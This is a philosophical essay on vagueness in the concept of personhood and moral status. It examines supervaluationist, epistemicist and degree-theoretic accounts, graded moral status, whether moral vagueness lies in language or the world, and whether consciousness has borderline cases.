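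For a moral word like "person", it seems more natural to say that moral argument can show that a precisification was unacceptable from the start. Supervaluationists may not welcome this, because if moral argument can rule out one precisification, it might eventually rule out all but one. "Person" would then have a sharp boundary after all, though one we could find by moral reasoning.

### Counting precisifications

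"Stage 45 is a person" and "stage 55 is a person" are both indeterminate, but stage 55 seems closer to being a person. We can capture this difference by measuring the share of precisifications on which each sentence is true, which is 1/3 for stage 45 and 2/3 for stage 55. McBrayer, who credits the idea to Matt McGrath, suggests that moral standing might follow this share. A being that is a person on one of 1,000 acceptable precisifications would then have less standing than one that is a person on 500 of them. The proposal gives some guidance about borderline cases, for which the theory otherwise gives only the verdict "indeterminate".

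However, it is unclear how to count precisifications. Suppose we find ten more acceptable precisifications that put the first person between stages 41 and 45. Stage 45 is now a person on 11 of 13 precisifications, although the range of possible boundaries still runs from 40 to 60. If there are infinitely many precisifications, as Fine allows, we need some way of weighting them, which the theory does not supply.

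The shares can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the being itself. If we accept the argument about feeling and discard the precisification that starts at stage 40, the share for stage 55 drops from 2/3 to 1/2. It would be strange if stage 55 lost some of its moral standing as a result, since it can feel and the argument was about less developed beings that can't.

A more fundamental objection is that what we owe a being seems to depend on what it can feel, want and understand, not on how many possible meanings of "person" apply to it. McBrayer could answer that the share tracks these abilities, since a more developed being counts as a person on more precisifications. But then the abilities are what matter morally, and we would do better to consider them directly. A different answer is that "persons have full moral claims" expresses an equally good moral principle on each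 precisification, so each should get equal weight. This treats the share as a rule for making decisions, which needs a defence against other such rules, and it doesn't show that a borderline person has a third of a person's claims.

### Vagueness about which cases are borderline

The three precisifications bring back the problem of two boundaries, because the borderline cases begin sharply at stage 40 and end sharply at stage 59.

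Fine responds that "acceptable precisification" is vague as well. Suppose it is unclear whether the right set of boundaries is 40, 50 and 60 or 38, 50 and 62. Stage 39 is determinately not a person on the first set, but its status is indeterminate on the second, because one precisification counts it as a person. So it is indeterminate whether stage 39 is a borderline case, and this is called higher-order vagueness. The same question arises for which *sets* of precisifications are acceptable, then for sets of those sets, and so on. Fine finds no natural place to stop, though he admits that our intuitions seem to run out after the second or third order.

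Some philosophers, including Wright, deny that there is an endless series of this kind. The Stanford entry reports Diana Raffman's observation that people don't talk about borderline borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people don't often repeat "million" either, although the result makes sense. If the series stops, a sharp line reappears at that level. If it never stops, supervaluationists have to explain vagueness in terms of a set whose own membership is vague. That need not be a contradiction, but the theory then describes how vague words behave without reducing vagueness to anything precise.

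### Does the view collapse into epistemicism?

Fine identifies truth with determinate truth, so "stage 45 is a person" is neither true nor false. He therefore has to reject the principle that "stage 45 is a person" is true if and only if stage 45 is a person. Since stage 45 either is or is not a person, the principle would make either that sentence or its negation true. Reasoning by cases fails too, as an example adapted from Roberts shows. If "stage 45 is a person" is true, then stage 45 is determinately a person. If "stage 45 is not a person" is true, then it is determinately not one. Yet it doesn't follow from the truth that stage 45 either is or is not a person that it is determinately one or determinately not one.

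Roberts prefers to restore the principle about truth and give up the gaps. Then "stage 45 is a person" is either true or false, but not determinately either. Williamson had already considered this version and concluded that it is just epistemicism. He could accept every row of the table and add that one column is correct but we can't know which. Supervaluationists must explain what stage 45 lacks if it is a person but not determinately one. They can't say that some acceptable precisifications don't count it as a person, because they explain "acceptable" in terms of what is determinate. If they say that we can't know it is a person, they concede Williamson's point.

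Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, accepts that the usual definition is circular but denies that the view collapses. He thinks we can explain indeterminacy by the attitude we should take toward it, which differs from the attitude we should take when we are merely ignorant. There may be facts about the inside of a black hole that nobody could ever discover, but we can still wonder what they are and divide our confidence among the possibilities. By contrast, if we know that stage 45 is a borderline person, Field thinks it is misguided even to speculate about whether it is a person.

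Field makes the difference precise with degrees of belief. He starts with an ordinary probability function P, which serves only as a device for calculation. The degree of belief in a sentence A is then the probability that A is determinately true:

Q(A) = P(determinately A)

It follows that Q(A) + Q(not A) = 1 − P(A is indeterminate). A doctor who doesn't know how far a human being has developed might think it 20 percent likely to be determinately a person, 30 percent likely to be determinately not one, and 50 percent likely to be borderline. Her degree of belief is then 0.2 that it is a person and 0.3 that it is not, and the remaining 0.5 is her confidence that the question is indeterminate. If she learns that it is at stage 45, which is borderline, both degrees of belief fall to zero, but she remains certain that it either is or is not a person. If she is considering whether an unresponsive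 patient feels pain, and is sure that the question has a determinate answer, her degrees of belief should add up to 1.

This gives supervaluationists and epistemicists something to disagree about. By Field's standards, the epistemicist engineer who spread her confidence over 21 possible boundaries was speculating about a question that has no determinate answer. But Field has explained only what it is to *regard* a question as indeterminate, and an epistemicist can say that people who do so are mistaken. Field thinks we shouldn't demand more of a definition, and he compares indeterminacy to objective chance, which we also understand mainly through its bearing on what to believe. Not everyone who believes in indeterminacy accepts his account of the right attitude, and Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, finds little consensus on what to think about a claim one knows to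 be indeterminate. Field later argued, in *No fact of the matter*, that making sense of indeterminacy requires giving up the law that every sentence of the form "A or not A" holds.

Field's attitude also fits badly with McBrayer's proposal. The shares for "stage 45 is a person" and "stage 45 is not a person" are 1/3 and 2/3, which add up to 1 as ordinary probabilities do. Someone who bases moral standing on these shares treats the precisifications much like rival hypotheses. On Field's measure, if we know that stages 45 and 55 are both borderline, we have zero degree of belief that stage 45 is a person and zero that stage 55 is. His measure separates indeterminacy from ignorance, but it can't represent the fact that stage 55 is closer to being a person than stage 45.

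## Degree theories: partly true personhood and partial moral status

Degree theorists hold that "stage 55 is a person" is truer than "stage 45 is a person", because stage 55 is closer to being a person. A degree of truth is a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Many philosophers also think that moral status comes in amounts, so that a fetus late in pregnancy has stronger claims than an early embryo but weaker ones than its mother. One can accept either idea without the other, since degrees of truth belong to sentences, while amounts of status concern what we owe to a being. The two are easy to confuse because both put numbers on the same gradual development.

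In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, Smith (2008) argues that any accurate theory of vagueness needs degrees of truth. According to Williams's review of the book, Smith reasons that if two things are very similar in the respects that matter for a word, then sentences applying the word to them should be very similar in truth. If every sentence is wholly true or wholly false, this principle must fail somewhere between the fertilized egg and the adult. With degrees of truth, "this is a person" can become true as gradually as the human being develops.

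### Adding up small losses

Suppose that stage n of the 100-stage series is a person to degree n/100, so that "stage 45 is a person" is 0.45 true. We then need rules for longer sentences. The best-known ones come from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If A has degree a and B has degree b:

| Sentence | Degree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | 1 − a | "Stage 45 is not a person": 0.55 |
| A and B | the lower of a and b | "Stages 45 and 55 are both persons": 0.45 |
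| A or B | the higher of a and b | "Stage 45 or stage 55 is a person": 0.55 |
| If A, then B | 1 if b is at least as high as a; otherwise 1 − (a − b) | "If stage 55 is a person, so is stage 45": 0.90 |

When every degree is 0 or 1, these rules agree with classical logic.

The sorites argument that starts from the egg begins with the premise "stage 1 is not a person", which is 0.99 true. "Stage 2 is not a person" is 0.98 true, so the step between them, "if stage 1 is not a person, neither is stage 2", is 0.99 true, as is each of the 98 steps that follow. "Not a person" becomes 0.01 less true at each step, so it is only 0.49 true by stage 51 and completely false at stage 100, even though every premise is at least 0.99 true. An epistemicist has to say that one of the 99 steps is false, whereas a degree theorist can say that all of them are slightly less than true.

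Degree theorists disagree about whether the sorites argument is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), Kenton Machina proposed in 1976 that a valid argument never has a conclusion less true than its least true premise. The sorites fails this test at the first step, where two premises true to degree 0.99 yield a conclusion true to degree 0.98. Other degree theorists require only that completely true premises lead to a completely true conclusion. By that standard the sorites is valid, but it does not prove its conclusion because its premises are not completely true.

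The general premise, that no single stage makes the difference, is also 0.99 true if we treat it as a long chain of "and"s, which would explain why people find it hard to give up. But the result depends on the wording. In classical logic, "if stage 50 is not a person, neither is stage 51" is equivalent to "it is not the case that stage 50 is not a person and stage 51 is". The rules give the first sentence 0.99 and the second only 0.5, though they sound equally plausible.

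### Half-true contradictions

The rules also produce strange results about borderline cases. "Stage 45 is a person and is not a person" gets the lower of 0.45 and 0.55, which is 0.45. Some defenders accept this, since people do say of a borderline case that "he is and he isn't". But "stage 45 is a person and stage 55 is not" also gets 0.45, and it should be plainly false, because stage 55 is more developed. Fine used this kind of penumbral connection against such theories.

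A different rule for "and" solves only part of the problem. It adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, counting any negative result as 0. Both of the troublesome sentences then get 0, but so does "stages 45 and 55 are both persons", which should be about as true as "stage 45 is a person". As Fine argued, no rule based only on the values of the parts can get all of this right. The contradiction and "stages 45 and 55 are both persons" each combine 0.45 with 0.55, but the first should get 0 and the second 0.45.

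The rule for "or" has a related problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with hedging. If you are a borderline case of a tall man, I can't sincerely say that you are tall, or that you are average in height, but I can say that you are one or the other. The hedged claim is safer than either of its parts, but Łukasiewicz's rule makes it only as true as the truer part.

Dorothy Edgington avoids these results by making degrees behave like probabilities. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, sets out the theory and criticizes it. Edgington calls the degrees "verities" and describes them as degrees of closeness to clear truth. "Not A" still gets 1 minus the verity of A, but "and" works differently:

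v(A and B) = v(A) × v(B given A)

Here v(B given A) is the verity B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. If we counted stage 45 as a person, we would have to count stage 55 as one too, so the verity of "stage 55 is not a person" would drop to 0. "Stage 45 is a person and stage 55 is not" therefore has verity 0.45 × 0 = 0. The contradiction about stage 45 has verity 0 for the same reason, and "stages 45 and 55 are both persons" has verity 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, as it should. Counting stage 55 as a person would not settle whether stage 45 is one, but it would raise the verity of "stage 45 is a person" to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. "Stage 55 is a person and stage 45 is not" therefore has verity of about 0.55 × 0.18, or 0.10, which is the difference between the two stages' verities. The arithmetic is the same as for shares of precisifications.

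Edgington likens the sorites to the position of a careful author who believes every sentence in her book but expects the book to contain a mistake. In a valid argument, the conclusion's degree of truth can fall short of 1 by at most the sum of the premises' shortfalls. When the steps are worded with "it is not the case that", the first premise and the 99 steps each fall short by 0.01, for a total of 1, which is just enough to allow a completely false conclusion.

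Keefe's main objection is that Edgington can explain why each step attracts us but not why the general premise does. The general premise is that nowhere in the series is a non-person followed by a person. Its negation gains 0.01 of verity from each of 99 places, so the negation has a verity of 0.99 and the premise has only 0.01. Edgington treats the individual steps as basic, but Keefe finds it more plausible that we accept each step because we already believe that such a small difference never matters, since most of us have never considered a particular step, such as step 37, on its own.

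It is also hard to say what would make 0.45 the right number for stage 45 and 0.46 wrong. Smith lets a vague word have several acceptable interpretations, so that no single number has to be correct, and *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth* argues that three values are enough to capture the central inferences in Smith's theory. A single scale may also be too simple for a word like "person". An animal that feels a great deal but reasons little and a machine that reasons well but feels little may each have some of Warren's traits, without either being closer to a person than the other. Degree theories also still draw a sharp line between sentences that are completely true and those that fall just short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mark Sainsbury's complaint that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", which is directed at drawing ever more such lines.

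### Degrees of truth without amounts of status

McBrayer moves directly from degrees of truth to ethics, suggesting that a developing human deserves more consideration the truer it is that he or she is a person. Kerckhove and Waller had objected that we must still decide whether a being with 0.5 or 0.01 of personhood has rights. McBrayer answers that rights need not be all or nothing. That may be so, but it is a further ethical claim that no theory of truth implies.

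Suppose a museum admits children free and charges adults ten euros. A degree theorist may think it 0.5 true that a certain fourteen-year-old is a child. On that view, it is also 0.5 true that she gets in free. It doesn't follow that she owes five euros, because the museum has no half-price ticket. Similarly, someone who thinks that a being has either the full claims of a person or none can say it is 0.45 true that stage 45 has full claims, without believing that any being has 45 percent of those claims.

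Conversely, an epistemicist can hold that moral status grows with development. "Stage 45 has 0.45 of an adult's status" would then be wholly true, just as it can be wholly true that a girl has reached 90 percent of her adult height. The degree to which it is true that something is a person can differ from its degree of moral status. For example, "This cat is a person" is completely false, yet most people think we owe the cat something.

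### Rights that strengthen with development

In a 1977 article, *Abortion and Human Rights*, which McBrayer quotes, Norman Gillespie defended the view that a human's rights grow stronger during development. He thought we could be precise about a being's rights "without drawing any lines". On his view, a newly conceived human has a minimal right to live, a fetus near term has a considerably stronger one, and its mother has a stronger one still. When the rights of the fetus and mother conflict, their relative strength depends on the fetus's stage of development. A late abortion therefore needs a stronger justification than an early one, but no single day of pregnancy makes a decisive difference.

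In *Abortion* (1994, first published in 1984), Warren Quinn criticizes an assumption he finds on all sides of the debate, that a fetus is either a mere mass of cells or a human being with a full right to life. He thinks that even a very early abortion needs a moral justification that removing a piece of tissue does not. Degrees of moral status would allow for this intuition, because an embryo could have some claim on us without having the claims of an adult.

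David DeGrazia's *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008) presents two models of how status might vary. Timmer, in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status* (2023), describes them as a "sliding-scale" model, in which status rises continuously with the relevant capacities, and a "two-tier" model, in which persons have full status and other sentient beings have less. DeGrazia had argued in *Response* (1991), a reply to a critic, that anyone who denies differences in status must accept that we have no more reason to save a person from drowning than to save a trout.

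But we can explain the choice between the person and the trout without appealing to status. The person may simply have more to lose, such as decades of plans and friendships. DeGrazia has also tentatively defended a view of this kind, the Interests Model. As Douglas describes it in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, all sentient beings have the same status, though some are owed more. A better test is a case where both beings stand to suffer equally. Shelly Kagan thinks that a harm to a human being is worse than an equally severe harm to a dog, but Lloyd argues in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* that our intuitions support this less than one might expect. The same question arises about abortion, since a late fetus may differ from an early one in what it can feel and lose.

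### Equality among adults

If moral status rises with reasoning or self-control, it should also vary among adults, who differ in both. A gifted planner would then have stronger rights than someone with a mild intellectual disability, which few people accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that gradations among beings below the level of persons may fit common sense, but gradations above that level would not.

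John Rawls offered a way to keep adults equal by basing their equality on a range property, which things have equally as long as some underlying quantity falls within a given range. His example is being inside a circle. Some points lie nearer the edge than others, but all of them are equally inside. For Rawls, the relevant property is moral personality, the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good. People have these capacities in different amounts, but everyone who has enough of them is equally a moral person.

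This is compatible with growing rights at earlier stages. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, describes a principle on which status increases in proportion to the relevant properties until it reaches a threshold. In the 100-stage series, status might rise steadily to 1 at stage 80 and stay there. Stage 40 would then have half the status of an adult, and stages 85 and 100 would have equal status. A defender of this principle still has to explain why differences in capacity matter up to stage 80 but not beyond it.

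The edge of the range is also vague. In *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, Floris and Timmer (2025) reject the common reply that this vagueness is harmless. They argue that a vague threshold must itself have cut-off points, since otherwise it would "seep over the whole continuum". This argument is weak because it is a sorites argument about the word "borderline", and a defender of higher-order vagueness will reject it like any other sorites. Their stronger argument is that we may be able to live with a vague line when little depends on it, as when parents tell a child to come in once it gets dark, but a great deal depends on whether a being has the full claims of a person. Jeff McMahan proposes an intermediate status for beings in the unclear zone. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, and McMahan's proposal does seem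 to leave us with two lines to justify instead of one.

The vague edge, like the epistemicist's hidden boundary, matters more the further status jumps there. Suppose it is unclear whether the range begins at stage 75 or stage 85. If beings outside it have no claims at all, whether we owe a being at stage 75 anything depends on where the range begins. If status instead rises steadily up to the edge, that being has a status of either 1 or 75/85 (about 0.88), so the vagueness makes little difference.

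Floris and Timmer likewise conclude that status should change only moderately at the threshold. They use an imagined scale of capacities on which a dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10, with the threshold for personhood at 5. They argue that the child's status can't be much higher than the dolphin's, because the two are close together on either side of an arbitrary line. If the child and the adult are equals, the adult's status can't be much higher than the dolphin's either. We must therefore give up either the equality of persons or their great superiority to every other animal, and Floris and Timmer give up the superiority. Someone who thinks a small difference in capacity can justify a large difference in status will not accept the argument.

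### What a status of 0.3 could mean

A status of 0.3 could mean that a being has weaker claims. On Gillespie's view, a serious risk to the mother's health might override an early fetus's right to live, though it would not justify killing an adult. We can't work out from the number 0.3 how serious the risk must be. Timmer distinguishes views on which the claims of the being with higher status always take priority from views on which they only count for more. On the second kind of view, we might accept a minor harm to a human being to spare a mouse a major one.

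The being might instead have fewer claims, each at full strength, such as a claim not to suffer pain but no claim to go on living or to make its own decisions. In that case 0.3 is a poor description, because counting claims doesn't measure status. Timmer suggests that children may have a right to unstructured play that adults lack, and adults a right to self-determination that children lack, even though the two groups may have equal status.

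The number is most literal as a weight in a sum. If everyone faces the same amount of pain, four beings with a status of 0.3 count for 1.2 and outweigh one adult, while three count for 0.9 and do not. This method gives a definite answer, but it can count the same fact twice. If an injury causes an animal half the suffering it would cause a person, and we then multiply by 0.3, the animal's injury counts for only 0.15 of the person's. The philosopher Nicolas Delon objects to Kagan's view on these grounds, because the animal's lower capacity for welfare has already reduced what is at stake for it. The weight also doesn't settle whether the being should have 0.3 of a vote in a collective choice.

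If moral status depends on both the strength and the number of a being's claims, there may be no single scale for ranking beings. One being might have a few claims that almost nothing can override, while another has many that are easily overridden. To give either being a single score, we would first have to decide how to weigh the strength of claims against their number.

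## Whether the vagueness lies in the world or in language

Worldly vagueness is indeterminacy that would remain however precise our language became. Epistemicists and supervaluationists can both hold that the world is precise. On their views, stage 45 of the series has a definite set of cells and connections, and it is hard to say whether it is a person because of a gap in our knowledge, according to epistemicists, or in the meaning of "person", according to supervaluationists. Degree theorists can locate vagueness in language or in the world. Rosen and Smith have argued, as Dougherty notes, that on the standard version of a degree theory our words refer to things that are themselves vague.

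### What worldly vagueness would be

Elizabeth Barnes and Robert Williams give one of the fullest accounts of vagueness in the world. In a passage that Dougherty quotes, they describe an indeterminate matter as one where exactly one of two possible states of affairs can obtain, but "it is simply unsettled which in fact obtains". We can picture this as a set of complete and precise descriptions of the world. Reality rules out nearly all of them, including any on which a thermostat is a person, but leaves open which of the rest is correct.

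Suppose three descriptions of the 100-stage series remain, which place the start of personhood at stages 40, 50 and 60. The earlier table of precisifications still applies, but its columns now represent ways the world might be instead of ways of using a word. This account therefore keeps classical logic, but it also keeps supervaluationism's puzzling result that some stage is the first person although no particular stage is determinately the first.

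David Lewis and others have objected that vagueness in the world is impossible or makes no sense. But Sud (2019), who opposes the idea, defines it exactly in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*. The definition uses a language whose words refer to all and only the fundamental properties of the world, and in which it is definite what each word refers to. There is worldly vagueness if some claim in that language is indeterminate. We can understand this condition without believing that anything meets it. The definition relies on the word "indeterminate", but supervaluationists also struggle to define that word without circularity. A better question is whether we have any reason to believe in worldly vagueness.

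### Schoenfield's argument

The apple Kidd's Orange Red is between orange and red in color. Schoenfield remarks that nobody worries about whether it is red. Once you have seen the apple, the only question left is whether the word "red" applies to it. Dougherty contrasts such cases with someone deciding whether to destroy a nineteen-week fetus. Learning that our linguistic conventions leave open whether "permissible" applies would not relieve this person, who would still have to decide what to do.

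Schoenfield argues that this difference has consequences for realists about morality:

1. Moral facts belong to the basic structure of the world and don't depend on what we think or say. This view is called robust moral realism.
2. Some moral questions are borderline, such as whether an abortion for a minor reason is permissible at 150 days.
3. The vagueness must come from our language, our ignorance or the world.
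4. It can't come from language alone. If small changes in use would change what moral words refer to, we could answer moral questions by studying usage, which is absurd. If they wouldn't, whatever holds the reference fixed either makes the words precise or is itself vague.
5. It can't come from ignorance, because the standard explanations of our ignorance don't work for moral words.
6. Therefore it comes from the world.

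Schoenfield assumes the first two premises, so she concludes only that if robust realism is true and there is moral vagueness, then that vagueness is worldly. The third premise is close to a definition, since she counts vagueness as worldly if it would remain for all-knowing speakers of a perfect language. She admits that some mixture of language and ignorance might be responsible.

### Why moral words seem to keep their reference

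In the story behind premise 4, Cheryl and her partner agonize over an abortion at 150 days, which they want only because they would otherwise miss a holiday. A linguistic anthropologist brings them surveys of how their community uses "permissible". They find from the data that usage fits only those precisifications on which the abortion is permissible, and are relieved, because they think they now know that they may go ahead. This is a bizarre way to settle a moral question, though it would be a sensible way to find out whether someone counts as "bald". On the view that Schoenfield is criticizing, the surveys settle the question because usage fixes what "permissible" refers to, not because they offer moral advice from the neighbours.

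Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons's thought experiment about Moral Twin Earth supports the same premise. In Sud's version, a twin community blames people for doing what it calls "wrong", as we do, but applies the word a little more leniently. Suppose the twins also protect whatever they call a "person" from being killed, and apply that word from a week earlier in pregnancy than we do. If a twin says that a certain fetus is a person and we deny it, we seem to disagree about what the fetus is owed. If the twin's word meant something slightly different from ours, we could both be right and would not be disagreeing. By contrast, if the twins call men with slightly more hair "bald", their word just has a broader meaning than ours.

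A word is referentially stable if it would keep referring to the same thing when its use changed somewhat. A vague word has several candidate referents, so it is stable if all of them would stay the same. Sud thinks that "person" and "conscious" are plausibly stable, even though both are open to sorites arguments. The intuition is strongest for "person" in the moral sense. If a foreign statute counted ships as persons for lawsuits, we would conclude that the word meant something different there.

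Stability also threatens epistemicism, because Williamson explains our ignorance of a boundary by how easily small changes in use could have moved it. If "person" is stable, such changes would not have moved the boundary, and the engineer's correct judgment that version 615 is a person would still have been correct. Epistemicists then need another explanation of why she doesn't know that it is a person. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) also counts the stability of moral concepts as a special problem for epistemicism.

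Schoenfield rejects two alternative explanations. She argues that Sorensen's appeal to truths that nothing makes true works only for truths that could have been otherwise, whereas basic moral truths seem necessary. Wylie Breckenridge and Ofra Magidor suggest that reference can be arbitrary, as if a lottery had assigned "permissible" one of its precisifications, but it is hard to see why a lottery's result should give anyone a reason to act. An epistemicist might instead say that we are ignorant of moral boundaries in the same ordinary way that we are ignorant of how many stars there are. Schoenfield answers that this view denies moral vagueness rather than explaining it. She is right, but a realist who prefers hidden moral boundaries to a vague world can accept that and give up premise 2.

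### Fixed reference without a vague world

The second half of premise 4 concerns what could keep a moral word's reference fixed while its use varies. The word might pick out a real division in the world, as "gold" may pick out a natural category. Its reference might instead be fixed by its role in practical reasoning. On Ralph Wedgwood's theory, a moral word refers to whatever makes certain inferences correct, such as the step from judging an action better to preferring it. Our word and the twins' word play the same role, so on this theory they refer to the same thing.

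Schoenfield grants that such a theory can explain stability, but she doubts that it allows vagueness to lie only in language. If one property fits the role best, the word is precise. If several fit equally well and usage can decide among them, one community's word might leave open whether Darryl may look away from his daughter for 30 to 35 seconds, and another's whether he may do so for 35 to 40. The reference would then shift with use after all. If usage can't decide among them, even complete agreement about every case would not make the word precise. She concludes that the vagueness would remain even in a perfect language.

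Sud accepts that moral words are stable but denies that this requires a vague world. If usage influences reference even slightly, a small change in usage will break a tie between equally good candidates. But if only the word's practical role fixes its reference, usage can't break the tie. Suppose it is borderline whether it is wrong to amputate a bystander's arm to save five lives. The act has one precise property, wrong-1, and lacks another, wrong-2. From "that was wrong" we infer that the agent deserves blame. Sud finds it incredible that this inference should be determinately more rational on one meaning of "wrong" than on the other. The word is then vague between the two properties, for us and for the twins, although both properties are precise.

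In response to the point about a perfect language, Sud invents the words "elecuark" and "quarton". One means being an electron and the other being a quark, but we never say which is which. Claims that use these words are indeterminate, although nothing about electrons or quarks is vague. So we should test for worldly vagueness only in languages where each word has a definite reference, whether or not anyone could speak them. One such language would have separate words for wrong-1 and wrong-2, and no claim in it need be indeterminate.

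This reply shows that stability alone does not imply worldly vagueness, but, as Sud acknowledges, it requires moral reality to contain a great many precise properties that hardly differ from one another, either as basic features or as products of some undiscovered moral theory. The 100-stage series would contain three real moral statuses, beginning at stages 40, 50 and 60, with equal claims to be called personhood. On views of this kind, as Dougherty puts it, no candidate has a "special ethical glow". A realist who believes that personhood marks a deep difference between beings may find this harder to accept than a vague world.

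### Letting the reference shift

Other critics defend the shifting reference that Schoenfield and Sud both reject. According to Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, Abasnezhad objects that the story about Cheryl assumes that data about usage can settle whether a word applies. Surveys cannot settle a case that usage leaves open. This is true of borderline cases, but Schoenfield's point also covers clear cases that Cheryl wrongly thinks might be borderline. If usage determines where the borderline zone begins, surveys could still show that an abortion at 150 days falls just outside it. Wen reports that Hawthorne questions a different assumption, that someone who learns which property a word picks out thereby learns which actions have that property.

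Wen uses Gareth Evans's theory of names to explain how the reference of a moral word could shift. "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland before it came to name the island, supposedly because Marco Polo misunderstood a report. In Evans's account, the information people associated with the name gradually came to fit the island better. Similarly, speakers who apply "permissible" to a disputed abortion add to a shared stock of information, and a large enough change in that stock shifts the word's reference. Wen answers the story about Cheryl by pointing out that speakers contribute to what their words mean without controlling it, much as people contribute to global warming without controlling the temperature.

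The lack of control doesn't solve the problem, because Cheryl could study whatever fixes the reference of "permissible" without controlling it, just as we can measure the temperature without controlling it. Wen concedes that robust realists may find the account hard to accept. It suits minimal realists better, since they take "it is a fact that genocide is wrong" to mean no more than "genocide is wrong". Schoenfield's conclusion concerns only robust realists, so this reply doesn't refute it.

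### Constantinescu's dilemma

Non-naturalists are moral realists who hold that moral properties are independent of our minds and irreducible to natural properties. They also hold that two things can't differ morally without differing naturally. Constantinescu argues that moral vagueness presents them with a dilemma, because the properties that vague moral words pick out must be either vague or sharp.

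Suppose moral properties are vague. One explanation is that speakers' conventions don't settle the borderline cases, but then moral properties depend partly on speakers. Another, which Constantinescu adapts from Rosen and Smith, compares a vague property to blue, which covers many exact shades without a definite limit. Being permissible would then amount to being permissible in one of many exact ways. If these exact ways are natural properties, permissibility seems to reduce to them, and if they are irreducibly moral, the non-naturalist still needs sharp moral properties.

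If moral properties are sharp, non-naturalists must accept either many nearly identical moral properties, as Sud does, or a single hidden boundary. A hidden boundary would imply unknowable reasons and sudden moral jumps, which Constantinescu also objects to. He allows that non-naturalists may be able to overcome these difficulties.

Barnes and Williams's account seems to avoid the first half of the dilemma. On their view, personhood could be a single irreducible moral property rather than a range of more exact ones, and it could be unsettled in reality whether stage 45 has it. But each complete description still contains a first stage that is a person. Non-naturalists would therefore have to accept that a tiny natural difference turns a non-person into a person somewhere in the series, even if it is unsettled where. Anyone who shares Constantinescu's conviction that large moral differences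 require large natural ones will reject this too.

### Where the vagueness of "person" comes from

The word "person" is partly descriptive and partly moral. When we call a being a person, we mean that it has full moral claims, but if Warren is right, it has them because of traits such as consciousness and reasoning. The word's vagueness might come from the traits, from the moral notion, or from both.

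Dougherty thinks a natural explanation of moral vagueness needs more support than it appears to. On this explanation, destroying a nineteen-week embryo is a borderline case of a permissible act because the embryo is a borderline case of a person, and "person" is vague in the same way as "red". But the embryo resembles a zygote in some morally important respects and a newborn in others, which might separately make both "person" and "permissible" hard to apply. To show that "permissible" is vague because "person" is, we need some way for moral facts to depend on language. For example, an act might be permissible only if a religious text allows it, and the text might forbid destroying any fetus that is a "person". Moral facts would also depend on language if morality consisted of the rules people would agree to under ideal conditions, and they would write those rules in vague words.

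Robust realists deny that morality depends on language in this way. If what we owe a being doesn't depend on how anyone talks, our loose use of "reasoning" can't make what we owe indeterminate. If we replace the word with exact measurements of what version 615 can do, then either one exact level of ability gives a being full claims, which makes that level a hidden boundary, or the moral facts leave open which level does. For a robust realist, then, descriptive vagueness matters mainly if the traits themselves are vague in the world, as some philosophers think consciousness may be. Williams identifies promises and contracts as an exception because they can turn almost any vagueness in language into moral vagueness. A country that has promised to protect "all persons" may have an obligation as vague as that phrase.

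Williams separates vagueness within a moral principle, such as a ban on killing innocent persons, from indeterminacy in how different values combine. His example of the second is choosing whether to give a bag of goods to a homeless charity or an arts charity. There may be no fact about how much art would be as valuable as sparing someone a night of sleeping rough. Similarly, there may be no fact about how much feeling makes up for a lack of reasoning. If so, an animal could be a borderline person even if we had measured both traits exactly.

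Anti-realists about morality reject premise 1, so Schoenfield's argument gives them no reason to believe in worldly vagueness. If moral facts depend on our attitudes and practices, those attitudes and practices may not have settled which beings have full claims. Constantinescu describes another option for philosophers who think moral judgments express attitudes. They can explain borderline cases by ambivalence. We feel the force of reasons on both sides, and we criticize people who settle the case by fiat for ignoring some of those reasons. These philosophers can also account for Moral Twin Earth, because we and the twins have conflicting attitudes about how to treat the fetus, whatever our words refer to.

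This explanation fits the nineteen-week fetus better than an appeal to linguistic conventions does. Someone who knows all the facts and still feels torn has a decision left to make, and can reasonably be ambivalent about it. But anti-realism about morality doesn't show that the world is precise, since traits such as consciousness might be vague even if moral facts depend on us. Schoenfield's argument also works in reverse. Someone who is certain the world is precise, and who can accept neither hidden moral boundaries nor Sud's many moral properties, has a reason to give up robust realism.

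## Whether consciousness has borderline cases

Many philosophers think that a being matters for its own sake only if it is phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. Someone who feels a pinch is phenomenally conscious, and so is someone who is dreaming. If consciousness is all or nothing, every being either has this ground for moral status or lacks it. We may be unsure about a fish or an unresponsive patient, but only because we don't know enough. If consciousness has borderline cases, there may be no answer to whether a fish is conscious, even for someone who knows everything about its brain. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2016) says that whether fish, fetuses and patients in vegetative states could have a borderline moral status probably depends on whether they could be borderline conscious.

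### The case for a sharp boundary

Simon compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it shines at all. Likewise, an experience may be faint or confused and still be an experience. When we try to picture a state halfway between feeling something and feeling nothing, we end up picturing either a faint feeling or no feeling at all.

Tye (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*, supports this with examples. A dentist starts drilling before the anesthetic has fully worked, and you can't say whether you feel pain or only pressure. What you feel is indeterminate, but you definitely feel something. In another example, you listen for very faint sounds through headphones and are unsure whether you heard one. Tye says that if you didn't, you heard silence, which is also an experience. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which people judged one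 long silence to be longer than two short ones of the same total length, an illusion that also occurs with sounds. In his view, how much you are conscious of can vary, but being conscious does not come in degrees.

Both examples involve someone who is awake and feeling other things. They show that it can be vague what a person is experiencing without being vague whether she is conscious. They are less useful for deciding about a snail or a fetus, where the question is whether there is any experience at all.

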